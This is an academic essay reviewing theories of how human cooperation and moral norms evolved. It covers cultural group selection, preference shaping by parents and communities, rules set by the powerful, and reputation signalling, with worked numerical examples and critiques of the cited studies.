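In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) cite a genetic study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which the largest *F*ST was 0.002. At that value, a gene for self-sacrifice would have to benefit the group by more than 499 times what the individual loses. They also measured cultural *F*ST among four herding peoples in Kenya and found values between 0.087 and 0.215. At those values, the benefit has to be only about 10.5 times the loss for the most similar pair of peoples and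 about 3.7 times for the least similar.

These cultural differences are smaller than they may sound. If half of all people across two equally sized groups accept a norm, an *F*ST of 0.215 means that about 73 per cent accept it in one group and 27 per cent in the other, while an *F*ST of 0.002 means about 52 per cent and 48 per cent.

Culture does not always have this advantage over genes. Handley and Mathew found that the cultural *F*ST between some clans of the same people was only 0.002, as low as the genetic figure. They also note that Samuel Bowles has published a higher genetic estimate than the others, which critics consider inflated.

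The condition applies to norms that put their followers at a disadvantage to their neighbours. Where punishment leaves people who break a norm worse off than those who keep it, followers no longer have this disadvantage, so no large benefit to the group is needed to offset it. Competition between groups then only has to favour one stable norm over another, which is easier.

Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, point out that the formula also assumes an act has the same cost and benefit however many other people do it, which is false for many activities. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, for example, need a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail out the boat, as well as a sailmaker and a blacksmith on shore. A village with only harpooners would catch very little. When people do best by taking different roles, large differences between groups (a high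 *F*ST) can slow the spread of a beneficial practice, because each group has too many people doing the same thing.

### The Kenyan herders

Handley and Mathew tested a prediction of the theory among the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. If this competition has shaped their norms, they should feel more obliged to help people who share their culture than to help others.

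The researchers asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about topics such as raiding, crime and family life, and used the answers to calculate *F*ST. They also presented 16 short stories in which the main character could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked participants whether the character had acted rightly. In some versions the stranger came from the character's own clan, in others from another clan in the same ethnic group, and in others from a different ethnic group.

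Approval of cooperation fell as cultural distance grew. In the statistical model, raising cultural distance (*F*ST) from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability that a participant would endorse the cooperative act. Geographical distance had no significant effect.

The effects of culture and geography are hard to separate here, however, because groups that differ more in culture also live further apart. The correlation between cultural and geographical distance is 0.93. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, and that differences in those norms were less closely tied to geography, with a correlation of 0.63. They also suspect that distance affects cooperation by leading groups to develop different customs. This partly answers the objection, but a correlation of 0.63 is still substantial.

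A less obvious problem is that the researchers assigned the same *F*ST value, the average for all six pairs of peoples, to everyone who read about a stranger from an unspecified different people. The analysis therefore mostly compares three kinds of stranger and provides little evidence about whether, for example, the Samburu feel more obliged to help a culturally similar people than a less similar one.

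The Rendille were an exception. Some of them read stories in which the stranger was a Samburu, and they were more willing to endorse helping a Samburu than someone from another Rendille clan, although the other clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak and depend on Samburu friendship, and suggest that Rendille elders may have shaped these norms by deliberation. That is plausible, but deliberation is a different process from cultural group selection.

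Handley and Mathew used stories to ask people what is right, which is a reasonable way to find out what norms require. But the answers do not show that anyone would share a well with a thirsty stranger, and some participants may have given the answer they thought respectable. Answers also varied with the story. Participants were most willing to endorse sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man on his way to hospital, and cultural distance made the least difference in those cases. They were least willing to endorse trusting a stranger to sell a cow and bring back the money.

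The study is good evidence that obligations among these herders weaken sharply at the boundary between peoples. Cultural group selection predicts this, but so do some competing theories.

### Markets, religion and fairness

Henrich and colleagues (2010) tested whether people treat strangers more fairly in societies that have institutions for dealing with them. Their study, *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, used three economic games in 15 populations. Participants could share money with an anonymous stranger, and in two of the games someone could give up money to punish a low offer.

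People made fairer offers in communities that bought more of their food, rather than growing or hunting it. Members of a world religion did too, though not in every game, and larger communities punished unfairness more. If fairness towards strangers came only from an evolved psychology that all humans share, it would be hard to explain why it varies with how people get their food.

The direction of causation is less certain, because communities that already trusted strangers might have found it easier to trade. Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz addressed this in a working paper (abstract reprinted in Lewis 2025, *Crossing Culture*). Between 1850 and 1920, railways and population growth gave some American counties much better access to markets, for reasons that probably had little to do with their residents' attitudes. Better access increased tolerance and trust in strangers and shifted cooperation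 away from kin. Migrants who moved to places with more trade adapted quickly.

That adaptation is hard to attribute to group selection because it happened so quickly. Norms of fairness changed within people's lifetimes, as they learned from new neighbours or found that honesty benefited them. Both studies support the view that institutions shape moral norms, but neither shows that fair-minded communities displaced the others.

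### Rival explanations

In *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, Qirko (2021) divides researchers who study the hardest cases of human cooperation, such as anonymous help to a stranger, into two camps. One emphasises competition between groups, along with the norms and markers that make each group more uniform, while the other emphasises individual decisions and the evolved psychology behind them.

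In *Groups in Mind*, Tooby and Cosmides argue that war is older than the human species and shaped the evolution of coalition psychology. They describe a coalition as an exchange among many people in which only those who contribute are entitled to a share of the benefits. This, they argue, is why people are quick to notice free riders. People also think of a group as if it were a single person with interests and feelings. Tooby and Cosmides call this "a useful delusion", which allows people to be angry with the group or grateful to it.

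Coalition psychology explains why people take sides so readily, but it has more trouble explaining who ends up on each side. Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples but deter raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom any given raider will never meet. Tooby and Cosmides describe ancestral coalitions as ranging from two people to, rarely, hundreds. The Turkana may learn from their culture that even Turkana they have never met are on their side, in which case the cultural and psychological explanations are compatible.

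A related proposal is that cooperation with strangers is a misfiring of instincts that evolved in small groups, where people rarely met anyone only once. Cosmides and colleagues' simulations of one-off encounters support this idea.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, reply that foragers did not live only in small groups. In 1771 a European traveller saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou together near the Coppermine River in northern Canada. Some 8,500 years ago, hunters in Colorado drove about 200 bison into a ravine, and the amount of meat they took suggests that around 150 people were involved. Other foragers built fences more than a kilometre long to trap pronghorn, an antelope-like animal.

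Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that they looked for examples where they expected to find them, and that any single case is open to doubt. Much of their evidence dates from the last 12,000 years, although they cite older communal hunts in Europe and Africa. Their examples make it hard to argue that cooperation among hundreds of people began with farming, but they are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice, since a hunter who helps to drive bison can expect to eat some.

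Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated both camps' theories and found that neither worked well alone. In their game, one player gives any part of a sum to a partner, who receives double and can then give something back on the same terms. When the same pairs kept meeting, generous strategies spread at first. Once everyone was giving nearly the maximum, it no longer mattered exactly how a player would respond to a less generous partner, so those responses drifted at random.

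This allowed players who gave more to stingy partners and less to generous ones to spread. Players who always gave back a little less than they received then outcompeted them, and cooperation collapsed.

Competition between groups also failed on its own unless few people migrated, the richer group reliably won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. People who migrated after cooperating but before the contest took their gains with them, sometimes to the opposing group.

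When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated meetings with group competition, cooperation survived under a much wider range of conditions. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. At that level, the formula above would require a benefit 13 to 24 times the cost, far more than doubling a gift can provide. Group competition could still succeed because repeated meetings already made cooperation worthwhile within the group, so competition only had to keep cooperation from breaking down. Efferson and colleagues expect that cultural transmission would strengthen the effect by making groups more different.

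Other critics argue that processes within groups are enough to explain these norms. People may adopt rules they can see are useful, or leaders may impose rules that suit them. Handley and Mathew object that such processes ought to have ended cattle raiding between peoples. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. The herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, yet norms still favour raiding outsiders.

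This objection is weaker than it looks. A Turkana ban on raiding the Samburu would benefit the Turkana only if the Samburu adopted a similar ban, and no shared authority can punish whoever breaks the agreement. People who understood their own interests might therefore keep raiding. Handley and Mathew also grant that their data cannot separate the direct effects of group selection from the effects of people choosing norms using a psychology that group selection shaped long ago.

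Cultural group selection is most convincing as an explanation of how useful norms could spread and last among people who are not kin. It is still unknown how much of human cooperation it explains. Richerson and colleagues, who defend it, say they cannot yet measure precisely how important it is relative to other processes, most of which could operate alongside it.

### What competition between groups does to norms

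Where cultural group selection operates, it should widen people's duties within the group. Handley and Mathew compare two imaginary norms. One forbids stealing livestock from relatives, and the other forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same norm. Both can be stable, but people under the narrower norm lose animals to their neighbours and spend more time guarding the rest. Over time, their population may shrink, move away or adopt the wider one. The surviving norm requires people to respect the property of strangers for whom they have no particular feeling.

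The process also favours *markers of membership*, such as a dialect, a style of dress or a rule about food. People can't see whether a stranger will return a borrowed animal, but if those who talk alike usually follow the same norms, the stranger's accent is a useful guide to whether to trust and copy them. Among the Kenyan herders, differences in norms about such markers also predicted who would endorse cooperation, though less strongly than differences in norms about raiding. Even an arbitrary marker can be useful, which may be why communities sometimes treat small matters of dress or diet as serious moral questions.

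A norm that benefits the group can be bad for everyone else. *Parochial altruism* combines generosity towards one's own group with indifference or hostility towards outsiders. The Turkana norm of courage is an example, since it protects warriors from desertion by their comrades when they set out to steal cattle from other groups. Men of the same age may beat and fine a warrior who shows cowardice on a raid, and from inside the group this looks like a demanding standard of loyalty.

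Efferson and colleagues found a milder form in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, where members of two groups, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played the giving game once with each partner. First movers gave more to members of their own group. Second movers tended to give back more than they had received from a member of their own group, and less than they had received from a member of the other group. The simulations predicted this pattern for a history that combined repeated meetings with group competition, but an experiment with two living groups can't establish what that history was.

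People can favour their own group without harming others. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) describes relations between Emberá and Afrocolombian people in two communities in Colombia. In economic games, participants gave more to members of their own group, but they were no more willing to pay to reduce an outsider's money than an insider's. They showed signs of preferring to take from outsiders in only one of the two communities. Open hostility was rare, and members of the two groups cooperated almost every day.

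How a group treats its neighbours probably depends heavily on what it can gain from them. Raiding benefits a group when its neighbours have cattle and cannot retaliate. Beheim and Bell suggest that selection might favour generosity to outsiders and skill in dealing with their customs when the neighbours have goods to trade or food to share in a bad year.

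## How people shape one another's preferences

Competition between groups can spread a norm only after some group has adopted it. Many norms probably begin inside a group, when people try to get their children, neighbours or followers to behave in ways that suit them. Part of that effort is *preference shaping*, which, unlike paying, threatening or informing people, changes what they want.

Suppose a villager would rather not dig his share of an irrigation ditch. His neighbours could pay him, threaten to stop lending him tools, or point out that his own field will dry up. Any of these might get him to dig, but only for the sake of the money, the tools or the field. They could instead bring up his son to feel ashamed of leaving his share undug. The son would then dig even if he expected no reward and thought nobody would notice.

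Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, combine these influences in one formula. A person picks the action *x* that makes the following as large as possible:

π − *A*₁(*x* − *y*)² − *A*₂(*x* − *e*)² − *A*₃(*x* − *m*)² − *A*₄(*x* − *G*)².

Here π is the material payoff, *y* is what the person thinks right, *e* is what they believe their peers expect of them, *m* is what they believe their peers will do, and *G* is what an authority prescribes. The weights *A*₁ to *A*₄ measure how much the person minds a gap between their action and each of the last four. Suppose a man thinks it right to dig for two days a year, believes his neighbours expect six, and minds the two gaps equally. Leaving out the other terms, he digs for four. If his parents had convinced him that six days was right, he would dig for six, even where his neighbours could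 not see him.

Payments and threats work through π, information works through beliefs, and preference shaping works mainly through *y*. The boundaries are not sharp. Alger and colleagues give the example of someone who sees no reason to wash their hands but, after learning how it benefits others, may come to think that they ought to.

### Why a community might ask for more than anyone is disposed to give

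Almost everyone benefits when the people around them are kinder, more honest and more obedient, and almost everyone can influence what others want by teaching, praising or shaming them. If enough people encourage the same behavior, a community may end up teaching a higher standard than any of its members was inclined to follow.

In an imaginary village, each household is disposed to give its neighbours two days' help a year. The giver loses 1 unit for each day. The receiver gains 3 units from each of the first six days and half a unit from each day after that, so every household would like to receive even a tenth day. But under a rule that binds everyone equally, each household gives as many days as it receives, and it does best with six. It gains 18 units and loses 6, which leaves it 12 ahead. With two days it would be only 4 ahead, and with ten it would be 10 ahead. The villagers therefore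 have a reason to teach their children to give six days, though none of them was disposed to give more than two.

In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) assume that people can tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, use punishment, reward, reputation and deception to encourage it, and differ in their power to do so. From these assumptions they derive the *self-interested enforcement* hypothesis, that the design of rules reflects how well each party can enforce what it wants. They accept that people internalise some rules, but think this often follows enforcement. Because the hypothesis is about rules rather than preferences, applying it to preferences also requires explaining how people go from obeying a rule to wanting to obey it.

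The premise that people gain from each other's virtue needs some qualification, because they do not always gain. A Turkana raider is safer beside a fierce companion than a gentle one, and a thief wants an accomplice who will lie to the police. Obedience mostly benefits the people who give the orders. So people have an interest in others being good to them and their allies, which may fall well short of an interest in general kindness.

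Parents have the best opportunity to shape other people's preferences, but their motives are mixed. Under kin selection, a mother should want her children to sacrifice more for one another than they are inclined to. She has much less reason to want them to sacrifice for strangers, unless other people will reward the family for it.

Influence also takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to others. If a woman spends her evenings teaching a neighbour's son to be honest, everyone who later trades with him gains, including people who never taught anyone. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, examine this problem in the case of punishment, where people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. They argue that modest punishment can still produce a lot of cooperation. Praise and disapproval also take little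 effort, and a parent, employer or chief may gain enough directly to make greater efforts worthwhile.

Efforts to shape other people's preferences can backfire. In a model from *Coevolution of actions, personal norms, and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021), an authority that tries to change a group's behaviour can have the opposite effect on individuals. People's demands may also conflict. Most villagers would like the young to be honest, but a father, a priest and a chief may each want obedience to himself. The argument that people shape one another's preferences works best for traits that nearly everyone wants in nearly everyone else.

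### What parents pass on

Bisin and Verdier's *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001) presents the best-known model of how parents shape their children. Each adult has one child and one of two traits, such as being scrupulously honest or not. The child takes on the parent's trait directly with a probability that depends on the parent's teaching effort. Otherwise, the child copies a random adult.

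Suppose 20 per cent of adults are honest, and that teaching succeeds with probability 0.5 in honest families and 0.1 in the others. Half the children of honest parents learn honesty at home, and a fifth of the rest pick it up from someone else, which makes 60 per cent. Among the other families, 90 per cent of children copy a random adult, and a fifth of those adults are honest, which makes 18 per cent. The share of honest people in the next generation is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.264. In general, if *q* is the share of people with a trait, its change in one generation is

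*q*(1 − *q*) × (teaching effort for the trait − teaching effort for the other trait).

Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.064.

If parents' teaching efforts never changed, everyone would eventually be honest. But in the model parents choose how hard to teach, guided by what Bisin and Verdier call *imperfect empathy*. They care about their children but judge the children's conduct by their own preferences, so an honest mother is unhappy if her son prospers by cheating. Parents in a majority, unlike those in a minority, can also leave much of the teaching to their neighbours.

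In the simplest version, a parent's effort equals the share of people with the other trait multiplied by the parent's *cultural intolerance*, which is how strongly they prefer a child like themselves. The efforts in the example are consistent with an intolerance of 0.625 among honest parents (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5) and 0.5 among the others (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). As honesty spreads, honest parents make less effort and the others make more. The two efforts become equal when about 56 per cent of people are honest, and that percentage then stays the same.

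A trait can survive because parents value it, even if it makes their children poorer. Bisin, Topa and Verdier, in *Cooperation as a Transmitted Cultural Trait*, apply this idea to a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays only once. Selection on payoffs alone would eliminate people who cooperate, but for various parameter values the parents' teaching keeps some of them in the population. The 2001 paper shows that parents put more resources into this teaching than is best for the population as a whole.

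The basic model does not produce a standard higher than anyone already holds, because parents aim only to reproduce their own trait. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) reviews later models in which parents may aim beyond their own trait. In one, by Michaeli and Wu, parents expect their child's friends to pull the child towards the average. Strict parents may respond by teaching a stricter standard than their own, or a milder one to spare the child the discomfort of standing out. Where exaggeration is the dominant response, families grow further apart with each generation. But permissive parents can also teach a more permissive standard than their own, so this is a better explanation of polarisation than of a general rise in standards.

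The basic model also treats children as passive, although some later models let them choose an identity after their parents have tried to give them one. The basic model's most distinctive prediction is that parents try harder when their values are rare. Evidence that they don't, or that parents mostly want their children to have whatever values are useful, would count against it. Another difficulty is that parents may misjudge how common their values are. In a model by Della Lena and Panebianco, majority members who underestimate their numbers may keep teaching so hard that the minority's trait disappears.

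### Why people stay open to influence

Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) offers an explanation of why natural selection did not favour people who resist others' attempts to shape their wants, even if those attempts are self-interested. Simon argues that people benefit greatly from *docility*, by which he means a readiness to learn from others and accept their influence. Docile people learn which plants are poisonous without tasting them. But they cannot check everything they learn, so a community can also teach them to do things that benefit others to their own disadvantage.

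Suppose docility gives a person *d* extra children on average, and the altruism that comes with it reduces that gain by *c*. Everyone in the community, docile or not, gains equally from the altruism of others, so docile people have *d* − *c* more children than the rest. If *d* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, they have 0.6 more, and docility spreads along with the altruism. Simon compares *c* to a tax. A community can raise it, but if *c* exceeds *d*, docile people begin to die out.

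Simon says this mechanism would be weaker if people could pretend to comply without anyone noticing, or could tell which lessons benefit them and which benefit only others. He thinks they can do neither very well. The mechanism also requires that what people teach be worth learning. *Simon's Selection Theory* examines his assumption that social organisations know better than individuals, and Rogers's snerdwumps show why it matters. If copiers do no better than investigators, *d* is zero, so learning from others brings no advantage to offset the fitness people lose through altruism. Simon's account needs knowledge that stays useful for generations and that few people could discover alone, such as how to hunt or process food.

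*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) turned Simon's idea into a genetic model of how people internalise norms. In the model, one gene gives people the capacity to internalise norms but slightly reduces their fitness. Some norms, such as good hygiene or planning for the future, more than make up for this loss. An altruistic norm reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, but it can "hitchhike" because people internalise it through the same capacity.

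Whether an altruistic norm persists despite reducing fitness depends on influences outside the family, such as neighbours, rituals and schools. Suppose nearly everyone in a population has the norm. Let *s* be the proportion by which altruism reduces fitness, and let γ be the share of children who didn't learn the norm at home but pick it up elsewhere. The norm is stable if γ is greater than *s*. If altruism reduces fitness by 5 per cent, for example, more than 5 per cent of those children must pick up the norm outside the family.

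Gintis argues that people pursue what they want rather than setting out to maximise their fitness, and that in a fast-changing environment the wants they were born with may be a poor guide to what benefits them. Someone who has never learned to value hygiene, for example, may not want to wash. He is answering the objection that people could follow norms when doing so benefits them and ignore them otherwise. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* adds that internalised norms save people the effort of deciding each time whether to comply, but also make behaviour less flexible.

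Gintis has more trouble explaining how the capacity to internalise norms began. If nobody has this capacity yet and people choose their mates at random, the gene for it can spread only if the useful norm roughly doubles fitness. The requirement is weaker if people who internalise norms tend to marry each other, if parents pass the norm on more reliably, or if the gene has some other benefit. Gintis finds these conditions plausible but does not establish that they held.

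The capacity to internalize norms also makes people accept bad ones. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (2001), Gintis shows that norms that harm both the individual and the group can be stable, and he acknowledges that people often reject or change the rules they grew up with. His models do more to explain why people can come to want what others teach them than to explain what others choose to teach.

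Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulate people who decide whether to contribute to a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. At first these people care only about material payoffs, but they can evolve the ability to value a norm for its own sake. This ability evolves much more easily where groups promote punishing free riders, while promoting only participation has little effect. Kido and Takezawa, in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, similarly find that norms that put punishment ahead of cooperation lead to internalisation. If these simulations are a good guide, a community that teaches people to be angry at shirkers will get more cooperation than one that only tells them to work. Evidence that people internalise norms just as deeply where nobody promotes punishment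 would count against this prediction.

Gavrilets and Richerson also find that most people usually internalise norms to an intermediate degree. A few are "oversocialized" and make extreme sacrifices for the group, while a few others are immune to norms. This fits everyday experience better than a model in which everyone absorbs whatever the community teaches.

These models show that internalisation could evolve, but not how people come to want what others demand of them. One proposed explanation is the *mindshaping* hypothesis, which holds that humans owe much of their ability to cooperate to a disposition to regulate each other's attitudes and behaviour, and to let others regulate theirs. On this view, someone who says "I believe stealing is wrong" is mainly promising publicly to act as a person with that belief should, and to explain themselves if they don't.

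*Natural Born Jerks?* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) illustrates how other people's disapproval can change a person's preferences with the example of Alice, a fictional woman who wants her friends' approval and announces online that she is going vegan. She keeps eating meat in private until a friend catches her with a pizza and gives her a disgusted look. The memory of that look makes her order a vegan pizza next time. After a while she no longer has to resist meat, and the thought of it begins to disgust her.

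The story is plausible, but it is not evidence that people usually change in this way. The hypothesis would be doubtful if people mainly used statements about beliefs and motives to describe and predict behaviour, and rarely held anyone to them. This is hard to test, because a single remark can describe or predict someone's behaviour and also hold them to it.

Following a norm in private does not prove that a person's wants have changed. *How we learn social norms* suggests that people may store a new norm as one of their own values, as a belief about what most people do, or as a default for when they are unsure. Only the first is clearly a change in what they want. Researchers could distinguish the first two by telling people that the majority has changed its behaviour. Those who were following the majority should then stop, while those who hold the norm as a value should continue.

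Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, raise a different possibility, that some of the willingness to follow demanding rules needs no shaping at all. They imagine a person, *Homo moralis*, who considers what would happen if others acted in the same way. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from doing *x* when a partner does *y*, such a person maximises

(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

The number κ is a person's degree of morality. Someone with a κ of 0 cares only about their own payoff, and someone with a κ of 1 cares only about what would happen if both people did the same.

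Suppose helping lowers a person's actual payoff by 1 and raises a partner's by 3. If both helped, each would gain 2. *Homo moralis* therefore helps when 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, or when κ is above one third. More generally, the condition is κ*b* > *c*, where *b* is the partner's gain and *c* is the helper's loss. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping kin.

Alger and Weibull model people who weigh their own payoff against what would happen if everyone acted alike, with κ as the weight on the latter. They show that selection favours the κ that equals the probability that someone with a rare type of preference meets another person of that type. Purely selfish preferences are unstable whenever people meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance. The model involves no competition between groups, and the preferences could pass through genes or culture. Evidence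 that our ancestors met partners almost at random would undermine the model, as would evidence that people's willingness to help depends only on the payoffs everyone actually receives, and not on what would happen if everyone acted alike.

If Alger and Weibull are right, some norms that seem to result from people shaping one another's preferences may require little more than people were already disposed to give. A norm that requires help when κ*b* is less than *c* would still require more than that. But their model assumes that everyone faces the same payoffs, so we can learn little from it about rules between a chief and his followers.

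In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) argue that people differ in which moral principles they hold, not only in how moral they are. In their model, several principles can be stable, including fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. At least two are stable in any given game, so people who hold different principles can coexist. In some games, "moral overdrive", in which a principle decides what people do regardless of the effect on their fitness, can also be stable, even though it never makes the population better off than it would be without the principle.

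### Rules among equals and rules made by the strong

The imaginary villagers chose six days' help because each household had to follow the rule it imposed on others. If one household could enforce the rule without having to obey it, it would receive 18 units from six days' help and 20 from ten, while giving no help in return. It would therefore want as many days from the others as it could get. The others might all learn to value hard work and generosity, as they would in a village of equals, but the standard would now serve the household that enforced it.

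Singh and colleagues predict that rules will favour the powerful where power is unequal, and favour them more as their power grows. Where power is roughly equal, they expect people to agree on rules that benefit them all and to enforce those rules together.

Food taboos are one of their examples. In several societies, including the Aranda of Australia, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Etoro of Papua New Guinea, rules about food benefit men, elders or both. The ethnographers Baldwin Spencer and Francis Gillen thought that the Aranda taboos kept the best food for the elders, especially the older men. Disgust, which Dale suggests is the reason taboos so often concern meat, would not explain why the old men may eat what others may not. Powerful people would also want to keep meat for themselves, so power could partly explain why so many taboos concern it.

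The anthropologist Edmund Leach's study of the Kachin of highland Burma allows a closer comparison because the same people lived under both arrangements. In *gumlao* networks of villages, families regarded each other as equals. Villagers owed their headman no tribute, and compensation for an offence did not depend on rank. In *gumsa* networks, which had ranked families and a single chief, villagers unrelated to the chief had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed. Offences against people of high rank required greater compensation, and only the chief could perform major sacrifices.

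The Kachin rules fit the hypothesis well, but they do not show that power came first. A rule that brings the chief meat from every hunt also helps make him powerful, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that rules can change who has power. Changes over time are more informative. Elders among the Suri of East Africa had kept order through institutions that weakened as younger men acquired guns and wealth. Something similar happened among the Enga of Papua New Guinea after young men got shotguns and military rifles in the 1990s, although Enga leaders seem to be restoring order. In both cases, rules lost force when the people who enforced them lost power. Neither case shows whether the young men had ever come to value the old rules for their own sake.

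People can make mutual rules without being completely equal. In the age of piracy, the law let merchant captains use force on their crews, and the rules on merchant ships favoured captains. Pirates, who owned their ships jointly and had no such law to back a captain, adopted more democratic rules and shared what they took. They did not treat the people they robbed this way. Rules among equals protect those with enough power to insist on them, so even a very fair community may have no obligations to outsiders.

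Powerful people can also make rules that benefit everyone, if their interests overlap with their subjects'. After a quarrel over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs announced that nobody was to borrow a horse without asking, and that anyone who tried to keep a borrowed one would be whipped. Rulers who expect to stay have more reason to make such rules than rulers who only want to extract what they can. The Incas made their subjects work for the state, partly to benefit the king and the priests and partly on public projects. Under Spanish rule, communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines.

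Singh and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their hypothesis, so the cases are not a systematic test of it. The hypothesis is also rather flexible. To explain why monogamy spread, for example, they suggest that poorer men may have become better able to press their demands, that women may have gained bargaining power, that other states may have imposed it, or that rich men may have wanted to keep their estates together. Almost any rule benefits someone, so testing the hypothesis requires a measure of power that does not depend on who gains from the rules. A harmful rule would be clear evidence against the hypothesis if it lasted even though the people who could abolish it understood the harm and gained nothing in return.

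Powerful people can shape preferences as well as enforce rules, which may make it hard to separate what serves them from what serves everyone. Elders among the Kurnai, Australian foragers, taught boys to obey the old men and to live peaceably with their friends. A boy who absorbed both lessons would probably have seen them as parts of one morality, though obedience mainly benefited the elders.

A leader may gain by making outsiders dislike the leader's followers. In a model by Hauk and Mueller, which Bisin and Verdier review, a leader's reward depends on the size of the group multiplied by how hard its members teach their children. Suppose the leader's group has a cultural intolerance of 0.6 and outsiders have 0.2. The group settles at 75 per cent of the population, its members teach with an effort of 0.15, and the leader's reward is 0.1125. If the leader provokes outsiders until their intolerance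 reaches 0.4, the group shrinks to 60 per cent, but its members feel more threatened and teach with an effort of 0.24, which raises the reward to 0.144. Only the leader is clearly better off, because the members have fewer people like themselves around them and work harder to pass on their values.

A community that starts out equal may not stay equal. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* describes a model in which people work together to produce something and then fight in pairs over their shares. Each fight changes the two people's ranks, which affects what they do next. People in the model can also internalise a norm of cooperation, and societies that start out equal become both cooperative and hierarchical.

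## Self-presentation and the morality people profess

People who want honest or generous neighbours tend to reward those who seem honest or generous. This gives everyone a reason to seem that way, whatever they actually want. Such self-presentation, deliberate or not, can make the morality a community professes differ from what its members feel and do.

Self-presentation need not involve lying. A villager who tells the chief that he enjoys digging ditches is lying if he knows he hates it. But he may have come to believe it after saying it often and winning approval for it. Or he may have always enjoyed digging and mention it only because the chief is listening. Evidence that people gain by professing a value therefore does not show that they lack it.

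### When a display is informative

Asking people whether they are trustworthy is of little use, since cheats will also say yes. A display of character is informative only if people who have the trait lose less or gain more from the display than people who don't. *Cooperating to show that you care* illustrates this with animals. A good fighter is less likely than a poor one to get hurt in a given fight, so readiness to fight can be a reliable sign of strength. A hungry chick gains more from food than a full one, so begging can be a reliable sign of hunger.

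Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, propose that people who punish a cheat who did nothing to them can show that they would not cheat either. Punishing should usually be less of a burden for trustworthy people, because they tend to have more allies to protect them from retaliation and more to gain from the victim's gratitude.

Suppose a village has 50 trustworthy and 50 exploitative people, and nobody can tell them apart. Anyone chosen as a trading partner gains 5. Some villagers lose 3 by punishing a thief and others lose 7, so punishing in order to be chosen benefits only those who lose 3. That group consists of 30 trustworthy villagers and 5 exploitative ones.

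A trader gains 4 from a trustworthy partner and loses 8 to an exploitative one. A trader who chose at random would lose 2 on average, but one who chose among the 35 punishers would gain about 2.3. If 20 exploitative villagers could punish for 3, a trader who chose a punisher would lose 0.8 on average. Traders would then ignore punishment, so nobody would have a reason to punish just to look trustworthy.

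Jordan and colleagues tested the idea online with a game in two stages. In the first stage, a participant could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. In the second stage, another participant was told what the first participant had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. The researchers tripled that money, and the first participant decided how much to return.

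Among 397 pairs, participants entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers. This trust was justified, because punishers returned 8 points more. In another 393 pairs, the first participant also had a chance to share money with someone, which is a more direct sign of good character. Only 30 per cent of them punished, compared with 41 per cent in the first set of pairs. Punishers were entrusted with just 4 points more than non-punishers and returned no more money, while people who had shared returned 22 points more than people who hadn't.

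Fear of retaliation does not explain the extra trust, since punishers could not retaliate in the game. But the experiments did not vary how much punishing cost different people, so they support the claim that punishment works as a signal more strongly than the explanation of why it works.

Jordan and colleagues suggest that people may punish out of moral outrage rather than calculation, gain a good reputation as a result, and keep punishing out of habit when nobody is watching. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because punishing in private no longer counts against it.

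The way people reach a decision can also be a display. A friend who asks how long the drive will take before agreeing to bring you to hospital seems less dependable than one who agrees immediately. In two experiments with economic games, participants could either check the exact cost of cooperating or cooperate without checking, or could spend more or less time considering the cost. They were more likely to cooperate without weighing the cost when others could observe how they decided. Others saw people who did so as more trustworthy, and those people did in fact behave more trustworthily. Someone who always helps without calculating will sometimes help when it is not worth it, so concern for reputation could lead people to help more than a careful calculation would justify.

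Acting quickly is not always a reliable sign that someone will cooperate, though. LEVYNA, a Czech research laboratory, ran three studies with more than 2,200 participants. Under time pressure, costly signals separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had more time, cooperators were more likely to choose low-cost signals, which predicted later cooperation better.

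### Why people profess strict rules

Many people say that stealing is always wrong or that promises must always be kept, though most would excuse a starving thief. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, argue that strict rules make it harder for cheats to hide behind excuses. If two flatmates agree to clean when they have time, a lazy one can claim to be overworked, and the other cannot check. If they agree on a rota instead, missing a turn is plainly a breach.

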